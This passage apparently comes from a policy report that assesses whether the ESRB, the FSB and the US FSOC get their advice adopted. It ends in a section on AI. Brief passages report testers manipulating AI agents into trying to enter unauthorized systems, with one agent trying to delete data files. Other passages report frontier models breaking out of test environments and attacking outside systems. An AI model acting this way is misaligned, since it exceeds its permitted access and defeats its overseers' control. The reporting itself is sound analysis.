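Austria acted eight months after the recommendation. Its new rules capped mortgages at 90 percent of a home's value and 35 years, and monthly repayments at 40 percent of the borrower's income. Up to a fifth of a bank's lending could exceed one of these limits, and banks that broke the rules faced fines. Austrian authorities reported that the share of loans on unsustainable terms fell. The speed of the response could mean that the recommendation had some effect, or that officials were already preparing the limits, which Austria's own financial stability committee had recommended. The response came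 almost six years after the first warning, and by then rising interest rates were already cooling housing markets across Europe.

Finland's case is better evidence that the grading itself can matter. The board had advised Finland to set nonbinding limits on borrowing relative to income until its parliament could authorize binding ones. In 2021 the assessors found that Finland had issued only general statements to lenders, and they graded it partially compliant. The Finnish supervisor discussed this finding with them and then announced that it would probably recommend such a limit in the first half of 2022.

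From January 2023, the supervisor advised lenders to keep a borrower's repayments on all loans below 60 percent of net income, calculated as if most variable-rate loans charged at least 6 percent interest. Lenders could exceed this limit for 15 percent of their new housing loans. The low grade, the discussion and the announcement followed each other closely enough to suggest that the board influenced at least the timing. But household debt was also rising, and the supervisor gave that as a reason for acting. The assessors then raised Finland's grade to fully compliant even though the law needed for binding limits still hadn't passed, because they gave that part of the advice no weight.

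The Dutch government refused to tighten its limit because it wanted to keep homes affordable for first-time buyers, and the governing parties wrote this refusal into their coalition agreement. In discussions with the assessors, Dutch officials again gave priority to affordability but did not dispute the assessors' conclusions about financial stability.

The Netherlands did act on bank capital, which was the responsibility of its central bank. De Nederlandsche Bank (2021) filed its own reply to the board, and from January 2022 it set a minimum for the risk weights that large banks apply to mortgages. These weights determine how much of a loan counts when a bank works out the capital it needs. The central bank expected the average weight to rise from about 8 percent to 13 or 14 percent. The minimum took effect two and a half years after the recommendation, but it appears to have been a substantial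 change for the banks.

### Would they have acted anyway?

Luxembourg shows how hard it is to tell whether the board's advice led to a policy. In June 2019 the board recommended that the country create a legal basis for limits on mortgages and then use it. Binding loan-to-value limits took effect in January 2021, but the legal framework had already been proposed when the recommendation came out, according to the local news site Delano. The 2019 advice was therefore not the source of the idea, though the board may have helped the bill through parliament, and its 2016 warning may have influenced the drafters.

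The assessors sometimes address this problem themselves. Denmark defended its refusal to add new mortgage limits by listing measures from 2014 to 2018. The assessors replied that Denmark had adopted them all before the recommendation and that the danger had remained. They also rejected Denmark's argument that house prices were falling, because the fall came after the period under review. Household debt in Denmark was 241 percent of income in 2021, the highest in Europe, and almost half of mortgage debt was in interest-only loans.

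Yet the assessors gave Denmark full marks for raising its countercyclical buffer from 1 to 2.5 percent. The increase followed a strategy of Denmark's own Systemic Risk Council and addressed many risks besides housing. Denmark might well have raised the buffer without the board's advice. The assessors excluded measures taken before the recommendation but did not ask whether later ones were already planned.

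Comparing these countries with others that received no recommendation would not show whether the advice caused the changes either. The board chose them because it thought their housing risks were serious and their policies inadequate. If they later tightened their rules more than other countries, the reason could be the advice or that they had more to fix. Finland's change after a poor grade suggests the advice may have had an effect, but the published record contains no case in which the board clearly caused a burdensome policy that a government would otherwise have rejected.

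### Central bankers and slow decisions

Critics often say that central banks dominate the board. If all 27 member states send their central bank governor, central bankers hold 29 of the 37 votes, enough to adopt a recommendation on their own. As a safeguard, members have a legal duty to act impartially and in the interest of the EU as a whole, without taking instructions from anyone.

Reforms have changed the balance only slightly. The European Commission reviewed the board in August 2014, and the European Central Bank asked for a place on it for its new banking supervision arm, according to the legislative tracker Parltrack. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2017)538* (2017) records that the Commission proposed changes three years later. The resulting 2019 law gave the chair of that supervision arm a non-voting seat, let some countries replace their governor with an official from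 another authority, and confirmed the European Central Bank's president as the board's chair. The Commission had until the end of 2024 to report on whether the board needed further reform, including whether a different model would work better.

Central bankers bring expertise to the board, and some of them can carry out its advice on bank capital themselves. But governments often decide mortgage limits and housing taxes, and their members can't sit on the board. This makes it easier for the board to criticize governments, but it also means that the people who rejected the Dutch mortgage limit had no part in the decision to recommend it.

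The board's slowness is harder to defend. It warned the first countries in 2016 and published the final grades on its 2019 advice in 2023. House prices rose in most of these countries until the market turned in 2022. In its final assessment, the board argued that many of the weaknesses were structural and that the downturn opened "new windows of opportunity" to address them. This is a fair point about tax rules, which governments can reform at any stage of the cycle, but limits on new mortgages do nothing for people who borrowed too much during the boom.

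Advice can also become harder to follow over time. Luxembourg's authorities considered adding limits tied to income but decided against it because interest rates and inflation were rising. They argued that the limits could make a downturn worse in those conditions.

### The board's work on AI

The board began to treat AI as a possible source of financial crises before issuing any formal warning about it. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the board's scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) ranked the features of AI that could make crises more likely or more severe. They put the difficulty of monitoring AI systems first, followed by dependence on a few providers and the widespread use of similar models, which could lead many firms to make the same trades at once. Their proposals included adjusting capital requirements, strengthening the circuit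 breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, and labeling financial products that use AI.

They also wanted AI providers to bear some of the risk their products create. But they acknowledged that financial supervisors, who can tell a bank how to use a model, have no comparable authority over the main AI developers.

In June 2026 the ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk to "severe", and on 7 July it published a warning about frontier AI, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) describes models that can find software flaws and carry out whole cyberattacks without human help. Software companies often have 90 days to fix a flaw before the researcher who found it makes it public. Turning a flaw into a working attack used to take experts days or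 weeks, but AI models can do it in minutes or hours. A bank that needs many urgent fixes may have to install them without proper testing or leave itself open to attack.

The board directed its warning at financial authorities and institutions. It wanted supervisors to take the new threat into account and to make sure that banks' directors were committed to dealing with it. It listed AI companies among the parties whose cooperation a good response would need, but gave them no specific task. It also called for the EU to have access to newly developed models, without asking any developer to provide it. An accompanying report names models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026), though the board said its concerns applied to any frontier model.

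European regulators responded quickly, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the warning. The European Central Bank asked large banks to prepare action plans by 31 October 2026. Its letter came out on the same day as the warning, which already mentions the request, and the European Central Bank's president also chairs the board. The banks have reasons to comply regardless of the board, because the European Central Bank supervises them. At the end of July, the three EU supervisory authorities issued a joint statement on the same risks. A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026) explains that the statement drew on the warning, but also on the European Central Bank's letter and a Commission action plan.

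No AI developer is an addressee, and the board's founding regulation gives it little scope to make one answer. The regulation lists only public bodies as addressees of warnings and recommendations. The list begins with "in particular", so the board might be able to write to a company too, but the duty to act or explain applies only to listed addressees, and only to recommendations. A developer could therefore leave such a letter unanswered without breaking the rule. The board could instead recommend that the Commission propose changes to relevant EU legislation, and the Commission would then have to act or give its reasons. The board did not do this in its June warning. It pointed to the EU's existing AI Act, which has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and promised to reassess the danger every quarter.

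## Financial Stability Board: the record of peer pressure among states

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) depends on members keeping promises they have made to one another. It can't impose penalties or, unlike the European board, demand an explanation from a government that ignores its advice. Its record is therefore a fairly direct test of peer pressure among states.

### From agreement to national law

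Most of the board's work starts with a request from the G20. The board then writes a standard or leaves the task to a specialist body such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where regulators from the major economies agree on common rules for banks. Members approve the board's recommendations by consensus, and the G20 endorses them. According to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), each country may decide when and how to carry out a recommendation, but the board expects them all to follow through because they all agreed to it.

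National authorities then report on their own progress. For bank rules, the Basel Committee publishes their responses in a table that marks each rule in each country as not yet drafted, drafted, final or in force. The committee also compares national rules with the standard and publishes the important differences.

Membership also carries an obligation to undergo peer review, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*. A country review covers one member, while a thematic review covers one reform across all members and usually begins with a questionnaire to national authorities. Experts from other member countries draft the findings, and the board discusses them before publication, so the countries under review can dispute the wording.

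As a last step, the board's chair writes to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors before they meet, often attaching progress reports. The ministers may then repeat the message in their own statement. Between 2009 and 2024, G20 statements mentioned the Basel III bank rules 27 times, more than any other financial reform. A government that still does nothing faces more reviews and letters, but the board has no equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force's blacklists.

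### The list of global banks

In November 2011 the board published a list of 29 banks whose failure could disrupt the world's financial system. It has updated the list every year since, usually with 29 or 30 names. The Basel Committee scores banks on their size, complexity, cross-border business and links to other firms, and on how easily competitors could take over their services. A listed bank must hold extra capital, known as a surcharge, of between 1 and 3.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

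The surcharge became law in the largest markets within four years. The European Union adopted it in 2013. The Federal Reserve followed in July 2015 with a rule for eight American banks. Its rule was stricter than the international standard and allowed surcharges of up to 4.5 percent. JPMorgan Chase was then about $12.5 billion short of the capital it would need. The other seven banks already had enough, perhaps because they had been preparing since they first appeared on the list.

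This is the board's best case, since the measure was costly and bound most of the world's largest banks. How much of the change the board caused is less clear. In 2010, a year before the list came out, Congress had ordered the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for the biggest banks. The board and the Basel Committee probably influenced the form of the rules more than the decision to have them. They supplied a common method and timetable, which gave each government some assurance that its banks would not be the only ones to pay.

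The new rules also did not end government rescues. Credit Suisse was on the FSB's list of systemically important banks when it collapsed in March 2023. The Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it up but instead arranged a takeover by UBS, backed by public guarantees. The FSB says the reforms kept that year's banking turmoil from becoming a more severe crisis. This is plausible because banks had much more capital in 2023 than in 2008, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the reforms.

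### Insurers, money market funds and crypto

The board tried the same method on insurers and gave up. It published a list of globally important insurers in 2013, stopped updating it in 2020 and formally dropped it in 2022. By then the International Association of Insurance Supervisors had developed a framework for assessing risks across the whole industry. That approach may suit insurers better, since their customers can't usually withdraw money overnight. But the list also had weaker support in the United States, where states supervise insurers. The federal officials who represented the country at the board could not easily impose a surcharge, except on the few insurers that the US council had designated.

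Money market funds are a clearer case of failure, because the danger was well known. After the run of 2008, investors fled these funds again in March 2020, until central banks intervened. In October 2021 the board gave its members a list of reforms they could choose from: make investors bear the cost of their withdrawals, require funds to absorb more losses, remove rules that encourage investors to withdraw in a hurry, or limit how much funds hold in assets that are hard to sell.

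A peer review in early 2024 found uneven progress on money market fund reforms. Seven members had introduced new tools or adjusted old ones since 2021: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States. Others were still working on their reforms, according to Risk & Compliance's *FSB review finds uneven implementation of money market fund reforms*. The five EU countries on the board share one EU law on these funds, so a single EU decision explains why all five are missing from the list. The US changes are also weak evidence of the board's influence, because US officials had published their own list of options in December 2020.

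It was difficult for any country to fail the review, because each could choose whatever it found easiest from the menu. All members told the reviewers that they had adopted policies for these funds before the 2021 proposals. The trade site Finadium reported that the reviewers then recommended that countries consider whether their existing tools needed adjustment, which a government could do without changing anything.

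Crypto-assets show a similar pattern over a shorter period. The board completed its recommendations in July 2023, and a peer review in October 2025 found "significant gaps and inconsistencies" (FSB, *Implementation Monitoring*). Uneven rules allow regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves to a lenient country and continues to serve customers elsewhere. Some of the progress wasn't due to the board either, because the EU had adopted its own crypto law a few weeks before the recommendations appeared.

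### Who had the power and who paid

| Reform | Agreed | Record | Who could make it binding at home | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Surcharge on global banks** | 2011 | EU law in 2013, US rule in 2015 | Bank regulators; legislators in the EU | About 30 banks |
| **Final part of Basel III** | 2017 | Due in January 2023; not in force in the US or UK by September 2025 | Mostly bank regulators; legislators in the EU | Mainly large banks |
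| **Money market funds** | 2021 | Seven members had acted by early 2024 | Securities regulators; legislators in the EU | Fund managers, investors and companies that borrow from the funds |
| **Crypto-assets** | 2023 | Significant gaps in October 2025 | Often nobody until parliament passed a law | Crypto companies and the countries that hoped to attract them |

The bank surcharge had two advantages. Many of the officials who negotiated it could write the rule themselves in their own countries, or at least draft the law. The costs also fell first on about thirty banks, at a time when voters were angry with banks and few politicians wanted to defend them.

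Central bankers worried most about the danger from money market funds, but securities regulators usually wrote the rules. Stricter rules would also have affected ordinary companies, which keep cash in the funds and borrow from them. Authorities often needed a new law before they could regulate crypto. Countries that wanted to attract the industry had a reason to wait, and much of the risk could fall on customers abroad.

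Part of the difference is that countries had much longer to adopt the bank surcharge than the crypto rules. But non-bank finance has lagged for a long time. A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Publishes Thematic Review* reports that an early peer review of rules for "shadow banking", or lending by firms that are not banks, found that countries had barely started. In 2019 the board again reported that these reforms were at an earlier stage than others, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Publishes Progress Report*.

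Even the reforms for big banks are incomplete where governments might have to pay. In October 2026 a peer review examined arrangements for temporarily lending public money to a large bank while the authorities wind it up. The FSB's *Reports to the G20* notes that the reviewers found more work was needed. A finance ministry gains less from risking public money than from requiring banks to hold more of their own.

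The final part of Basel III is the best evidence that regulators' domestic powers are not enough to ensure that an international standard is adopted. It too applied to banks, and American regulators could have adopted it without a new law. They proposed a version in 2023, six years after the agreement, but banks campaigned against it and the regulators never finished it. By September 2025 the United States had no new timetable. The United Kingdom had postponed its rules to 2027, and the EU had delayed the part covering banks' trading. Both cited uncertainty about American plans.

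In 2011 each government could tell its banks that foreign competitors would face the same costs. Once the United States held back, that argument supported delay everywhere else, and peer pressure worked in reverse. The board could tell its members who was late, but this also let them know that they could delay without putting their own banks at a disadvantage.

### The board reviews its own record

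By 2025 members were so worried about delays that the G20, then led by South Africa, asked the board to review 15 years of efforts to implement reforms. The board appointed Randal Quarles to lead the review. It called him an external chair, although he had chaired the board itself until 2021 and had led bank supervision at the Federal Reserve for most of the four years after the 2017 Basel agreement. His four colleagues came from the Saudi and Japanese central banks, the German financial regulator and the Bank for International Settlements. One of them, Ryozo Himino, also led the committee that monitored the reforms.

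These ties gave the group reasons to be lenient, so its criticism carries some weight. Its interim report of October 2025 concluded that "full, timely and consistent implementation has not been completely achieved", despite years of active monitoring. Quarles described the recent delays as a concerning trend. The group found that countries had most fully carried out the reforms agreed soon after the 2008 crisis, while some later reforms still lagged badly after a decade. Possible reasons it gave were that memories of the crisis had faded and that the COVID-19 pandemic had diverted regulators' attention.

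The results by area were mixed:

- **Derivatives:** The rules for contracts traded privately between firms were almost complete, and the remaining gaps were in countries with little of the trade.
- **Basel III:** Most countries had adopted the 2010 standards, though often long after the deadline. Gaps in the 2017 standards mattered more than a count of countries suggests, because the United States and the United Kingdom have such large banking systems.
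- **Pay:** Banks had gone further than insurers and asset managers in changing pay practices that reward excessive risk.
- **Non-bank finance:** Progress was uneven, with gaps in the rules for money market funds and other funds that promise quick withdrawals.

If countries keep to their current plans, Basel III will have taken nearly 20 years from its beginnings to full adoption. The group argued that this delay mattered because non-bank lenders had grown quickly in the meantime, and their links with banks created risks that regulators had not faced when they started. Similarly, an AI rule that took even two years to adopt might apply to models that no longer led the field.

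The interim report has two weaknesses as evidence. The group did no new monitoring and relied on earlier reports, many of which contain countries' self-reported information. It also deliberately postponed the question of why countries had fallen behind. In his foreword to the board's annual report (FSB, 2026), chair Andrew Bailey promised that the next phase would look for the root causes of the slowdown.

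The second report came out in October 2026 and focused on how the board designs its policies and whether this helps countries carry them out. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reproduces the board's summary. Clearer and more practical recommendations would probably help, particularly after the menu of fund reforms. But better drafting can't do much when a member understands a rule and has decided not to adopt it, which was at least partly the case with the American delay on Basel III.

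### Sound practices for banks that use AI

The board's first detailed advice on AI was even less demanding than its advice on money market funds. On 10 June 2026 it proposed 12 "sound practices" for banks, insurers and other financial institutions that use AI, aimed mainly at their boards and senior managers. The FSB (2026) said in its press release that the practices were not meant to set an international standard, prescribe one approach or influence firms' choice of technology. They were also not written for the recent risks from frontier AI, although some might help.

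The final version followed on 15 October. It advises firms to keep records of where they use AI, test systems before and during use, have people supervise them, and plan for problems at outside AI providers. After the consultation, the board added material on documentation, transparency, outside suppliers and AI agents, which can carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. In one case study, a large life insurer's testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

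The board went from draft to final text in four months, which is very fast by its standards, and a binding rule would have taken much longer. But the practices may add little to what large firms already do. The board drew its case studies from financial institutions' existing work, and Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes the practices as bringing together what major regulators were already starting to expect. If most banks report in a few years that they follow all 12, that will be weak evidence of the board's influence.

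Skadden, a law firm, nevertheless expects the practices to affect how supervisors examine banks, and advises clients to compare their own arrangements with them. Such examinations are the most likely way for the text to gain force. A bank can find it difficult to ignore an examiner who asks why it has no list of its AI systems, even if the list began as a voluntary suggestion. Some of the pressure could then reach AI developers through their contracts with banks, because the practice on outside suppliers includes considering how transparent a provider is. But a bank that buys a small share of a developer's services would have limited bargaining power, and the practices give it no right to information.

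The FSB (2026) published a list of more than 120 organizations and individuals that responded to its consultation on draft advice about how banks should use AI. The list includes JPMorgan Chase, UBS, Visa, Mastercard, bank and insurance associations from several continents, and many small AI firms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI, which build the leading models, are not on it. They may have responded confidentially, since respondents could ask the board not to publish their comments, or left the matter to trade groups such as techUK and the US Chamber of Commerce, which did respond. The board had also consulted financial firms' technology vendors while preparing the draft, according to the FSB (2026) consultation page.

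### The letter on frontier AI

Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, discussed the risks from frontier AI in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors published on 31 August 2026. According to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, he called cyberattacks using these models the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. AI could change the speed, scale and cost of attacks, and many banks depend on the same few technology suppliers, so a single attack could disrupt a large part of the system.

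The letter contained different requests for different groups:

| Addressee | Request |
|---|---|
| **Governments and public authorities** | Support the safe release and use of advanced models through coordinated measures, and close gaps in national safeguards |
| **Financial firms** | Fix software flaws faster, and be able to rebuild critical systems from nothing after an attack |
| **Technology providers** | Strengthen their own defenses, and prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once |

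Financial firms received the most concrete advice, and their supervisors can turn it into requirements. The request to governments was more ambitious but much vaguer. Bailey observed that many countries had no safeguards for developing and releasing advanced models, and he wanted these gaps closed as a global priority. The FSB (2026) summary of the letter refers only to "appropriate steps" and names no particular safeguard or deadline, so a later peer review would have little to measure.

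Bailey's letter did not address AI developers separately. "Technology providers" may include them, but the passage was mainly about suppliers whose failure would interrupt banking. Neither Martin's article nor Muncaster's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (2026) includes a reply from a developer. That absence is weak evidence of indifference, because both articles appeared the day after the letter was published and it contained little for a developer to accept or refuse. Both articles also mention that AI companies had recently reported models breaking out of test environments and attacking outside systems, but the companies disclosed those incidents before the letter, so they weren't responding to it.

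Most of his readers also lacked the authority to do what he asked about model releases. Finance ministers and central bank governors have power over banks, but in most countries they don't decide when a company may release an AI model. The European Commission is an exception, since it sits on the board and also enforces the EU's AI Act. Most of the others would first have to persuade another ministry or a legislature, as they did with crypto. A similar board for AI, which several scholars and companies have proposed, would face the same problem unless its members could regulate developers at home.

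## Financial Stability Oversight Council: four case histories

Officials on the Financial Stability Board often have to persuade another ministry or a legislature at home before their countries act. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has fewer such obstacles because its voting members run the agencies that write most US financial rules. It can also demand a written answer from a regulator or designate a company for Federal Reserve supervision. Advice should therefore be at least as likely to work here as anywhere else in finance. But the council has rarely used its formal powers in 15 years, and its most costly effects on companies came from designation rather than advice.

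### Money market funds

A money market fund normally buys back its shares at exactly one dollar, even when its holdings are worth slightly less. US rules allowed this as long as the true value stayed within half a cent of a dollar. If a fund with 100 shares holds assets worth $99.60 and investors redeem 50 shares at a dollar each, only $49.60 remains for the other 50. Those shares are then worth 99.2 cents each, and the fund can no longer round up to a dollar. Anyone who suspects a loss therefore has a reason to redeem before others do. In 2008 investors withdrew more than $300 billion from prime funds, which lend to banks and companies, and the Treasury guaranteed more than $3 trillion of fund shares to help stop the run.

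In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made money market funds hold safer assets but kept their fixed share price. The council called for deeper reform in its 2011 and 2012 annual reports. In August 2012 the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, dropped a staff proposal because three commissioners would not support it, according to JD Supra's *Money Market Funds FSOC Proposes Reform* (2012).

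That November the council voted unanimously to make its first use of section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets it recommend stricter rules to a regulator. The Congressional Research Service notes that Schapiro had reportedly asked it to do so. Agency heads vote on the council as individuals, even if a commission runs their agency, so she could support advice that most of her fellow commissioners opposed. She used the council much as the mine safety directors whom Ayres and Braithwaite interviewed had used visiting inspectors.

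FSOC's *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012) offered three options, which the SEC could also combine:

- **A floating price:** Funds would buy back shares at their market value.
- **A small buffer and delayed withdrawals:** Funds would set aside up to 1 percent of their assets to absorb losses. They would also hold back 3 percent of an investor's recent balance above $100,000 for 30 days. Someone withdrawing $1 million would wait a month for $27,000 of it, and could lose that money if the fund's losses exceeded the buffer.
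- **A larger buffer:** Funds would set aside 3 percent, possibly less if they also spread their investments more widely.

ICI's *FSOC Recommendations, 2013*, a page from the fund industry's trade association, describes fees and temporary bans on withdrawals, known as gates, as the only viable option for prime funds. ICI also accused the council of exceeding its legal authority, so even non-binding advice drew legal objections. The council had left fees and gates out of its three options, which Morgan Lewis' *FSOC Turns Up the Heat on Money Market Fund Reform* (2012) interpreted as a rejection. The council asked supporters of such measures to address the concern that they could make runs worse, since investors who expect a gate have a reason to withdraw before it is imposed.

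The SEC never had to reply formally, because its 90 days to act or explain would have started only with a final recommendation, and the council had issued only a proposal. At the SEC chair's request, the council extended the comment period to 15 February 2013, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Extends Comment Period for Proposed Recommendations* (2013). The SEC proposed its own rules later that year and adopted them in July 2014. A week later the council announced that it was "not proceeding at this time" to a final recommendation, in a statement republished by Mondo Visione. The Congressional Research Service counts the proposal as the only use of section 120 by November 2025, so no US regulator had by then had to act or explain under it.

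The 2014 rules were a compromise between the two sides. The SEC required institutional prime and tax-exempt funds to use a floating price, and let all prime and tax-exempt funds impose fees and gates. Funds for ordinary savers kept the fixed price. Sheila Bair, a former head of the federal deposit insurer, had said that the SEC's 2013 proposal did not do enough to protect taxpayers, investors and the financial system, according to American Banker's *SEC Money Market Plan Falls Short, Critics Charge*.

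A fund could charge withdrawal fees or temporarily suspend withdrawals once its easily sold assets fell below 30 percent of the total, so in the run of March 2020 investors had an incentive to leave before the share fell that far. The council had raised this concern in 2012. In July 2023 the SEC barred funds from suspending withdrawals in this way, required them to hold more assets they could sell quickly, and made institutional prime funds charge departing investors a fee during heavy withdrawals.

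The council probably helped end the SEC's deadlock. The commission went from abandoning a vote to proposing a rule in less than a year, and a formal recommendation would have forced the reluctant commissioners to defend their position in writing. But the SEC also got a new chair in 2013, and its staff had published a study in November 2012 that gave the commissioners more evidence. The floating price was a burden on the industry, because investors moved about a trillion dollars from prime funds to government funds around the time it took effect. But the reform did not prevent the next run, and the council gave up its best chance to press its objection to gates when it accepted the 2014 rules. The council played an even smaller role in the later reform, since regulators coordinated their response to the 2020 run in a smaller group outside it.

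### AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife

The council has designated four nonbank companies, and none of them still has that status:

| Company | Designated | Released | Reason for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIG** | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council decision |
| **GE Capital** | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council decision after the company shrank |
| **Prudential** | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council decision |
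| **MetLife** | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, changed the most. It disposed of $272 billion of assets, cut its use of short-term funding by 86 percent and reorganized its corporate structure. These costly changes reduced the risks that had worried the council. Escaping designation was one motive, but General Electric also wanted to return to manufacturing, and its shareholders had commercial reasons to favor the sale. Even if designation was the main motive, the case is evidence about the effect of a binding power, not of advice.

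MetLife challenged its designation, and a federal district court threw it out on three grounds, which FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) for the December meeting summarize. The court found that the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into serious trouble, had not adequately specified and quantified how that trouble would threaten the financial system, and had ignored what designation would cost the company.

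The first objection is the hardest for any systemic risk council to answer. The council had analyzed what would happen if MetLife were in distress, without estimating how likely that was. This is a sensible way to prepare for rare disasters, whose probability nobody can estimate well. But without any estimate of likelihood, a council could justify supervising almost any large company, and the company would have little to argue against. The government appealed the ruling, then dropped the appeal in 2018 after the administration changed.

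The council's later decisions did little to improve its credibility. It released Prudential from designation even though the insurer's total assets had grown since it was designated, and it redacted much of its 66-page explanation. In 2019 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said one benefit of designation had been that it encouraged companies to take less risk. That fairly describes GE Capital, but the public evidence that Prudential took less risk is much less convincing.

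The Congressional Research Service suggests that designation may have been politically untenable. The four designated companies could plausibly complain that the council had singled them out, and three of them were insurers, which Congress had left to state regulators. The SEC, a member of the council, reportedly helped the fund industry it oversaw resist the designation of asset managers. The Federal Reserve had trouble adapting bank rules to insurers and never finished the special standards it had planned for them. It could not show the companies or the public exactly what designation would achieve.

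The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found other weaknesses in 2014. The council had based its designations only on the danger from a company's distress, not from its activities. The GAO recommended better tracking and fuller public explanations of the council's decisions.

The council's similar power to designate financial market utilities, which settle payments or trades between financial firms, has caused far less trouble. It designated eight in 2012, and all eight still had that status in 2025. They kept their existing regulators, and their new obligations resembled the rules they already followed. They also gained access to accounts and emergency loans at the Federal Reserve. MetLife's designation would have brought it a new regulator and unfamiliar rules with no comparable benefit.

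### Designation rules that change with the administration

The law specifies little about how the council should choose companies, so the council publishes guidance, which it has repeatedly rewritten. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) is the latest proposal.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First step** | Screen companies | Address risky activities | Depends on the risk | Address risky activities |
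| **Cost-benefit analysis** | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Harm that counts as a threat** | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of finance's ability to support the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy |

The 2019 and 2026 versions also require an estimate of how likely a company is to get into trouble. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that this is consistent with the MetLife ruling. A court decision about one company has therefore influenced how the council expects to treat all companies, although a different majority can drop the requirement, as one did in the 2023 guidance.

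The council voted unanimously to publish the 2026 proposal, according to the U.S. Treasury. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the plan as a return to dealing first with specific activities. If many firms make the same dangerous loans, a rule for all of them is fairer and probably more effective than supervising the largest. But the council can only recommend such a rule, and from 2019, when it first announced this approach, to late 2025, regulators adopted almost no systemic risk rules of this kind.

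Defenders of the designation power therefore oppose the proposal. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations Undermines its Ability to Address Systemic* (2026) warns that it would weaken protection against risks from insurers, mortgage lenders, and private equity and credit firms. The group made the same case with the Sierra Club and a consumer organization in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* also says the bar would be "very high".

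Two additions to the proposal could make the council's advice more useful. The council could write to a regulator about a risk and ask it to reply by a deadline with what it plans to do. This would avoid the public consultation that section 120 requires, but the regulator would have no statutory duty to answer. The council also intends to tell a company under review what it could change to avoid designation.

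The second addition resembles the enforcement pyramid, with advice at the bottom and designation above it. But a company has little reason to pay for changes unless it believes the council might designate it, and there is no public record of the council starting a designation since 2014. The council was still working on the final text in July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) for that month's meeting.

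### Stablecoins and other requests to Congress

When no regulator has the power to deal with a risk, the council can ask Congress for a new law. Stablecoins are crypto tokens whose issuers promise to keep their value fixed, usually at one dollar. They can suffer runs much as money market funds do, because holders who doubt the reserves have an incentive to cash in first.

A smaller group of officials acted on stablecoins before the council did. In November 2021 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets and two bank regulators asked Congress to let only insured banks issue them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the council highlighted stablecoins in its annual report the following month but made no recommendation of its own. It asked for a federal law in an October 2022 report on digital assets and repeated the request in later annual reports. In July 2025 Congress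 passed the GENIUS Act, which requires issuers to back their coins fully with safe assets such as cash and short-term government debt.

The council had asked for a stablecoin law and Congress eventually passed one, but the council deserves limited credit. The act lets companies other than banks issue stablecoins, contrary to the working group's central recommendation. Much of the crypto industry wanted a law that would make its products respectable, and President Trump supported one. Officials also saw the act as more than protection against runs. At the council's September 2025 meeting, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, took it as a clear direction to encourage innovation. The council's years of warnings may have helped persuade legislators to require safe reserves, but there is no good evidence that Congress would have left them out without those warnings.

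Four months after the act became law, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that Congress had not acted on the council's recommendations. That seems too harsh if it includes stablecoins, since Congress did pass the kind of law the council had requested, but it is more accurate as a judgment of the council's influence. In several annual reports, the council also asked Congress to reform Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies, and Congress did not. That reform would have upset powerful interests, while the stablecoin law had an industry campaigning for it.

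The council has also sometimes left out easy requests. In 2021 it did not ask Congress to help replace LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark that was about to disappear from many contracts, even though the House had already passed a bill and the Treasury had endorsed it. A recommendation would have counted as a success for the council without necessarily changing anything.

In December 2025 the council made a narrower request, asking Congress to give the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, adequate powers to examine the two firms' outside service providers. This would be a better test of the council's influence than the stablecoin case, because the request is specific and has no obvious industry campaign behind it.

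### Artificial intelligence

The council first named AI as a vulnerability in its December 2023 annual report. It mainly advised regulators and financial institutions to monitor the technology and build expertise. Such advice is easy to accept, but it is hard to check whether it has been followed. Most recommendations in the annual reports are for agencies to watch a problem or continue what they are already doing.

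A mention in the annual report also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. The council's 2022 report included a box (page 38) on the danger that rising interest rates posed to banks, insurers and pension funds. Regulators took no public action before the following spring, when three of the four largest bank failures in US history occurred. Interest rates contributed heavily to those failures. Some supervisors may have acted privately, but if so, they did not do enough to prevent them.

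Under Bessent, the council treated AI more as an opportunity. FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) for September describe plans for an AI working group that would look at how member agencies could use the technology and what was holding them back. By December the group had three tasks:

1. Help the agencies adopt AI.
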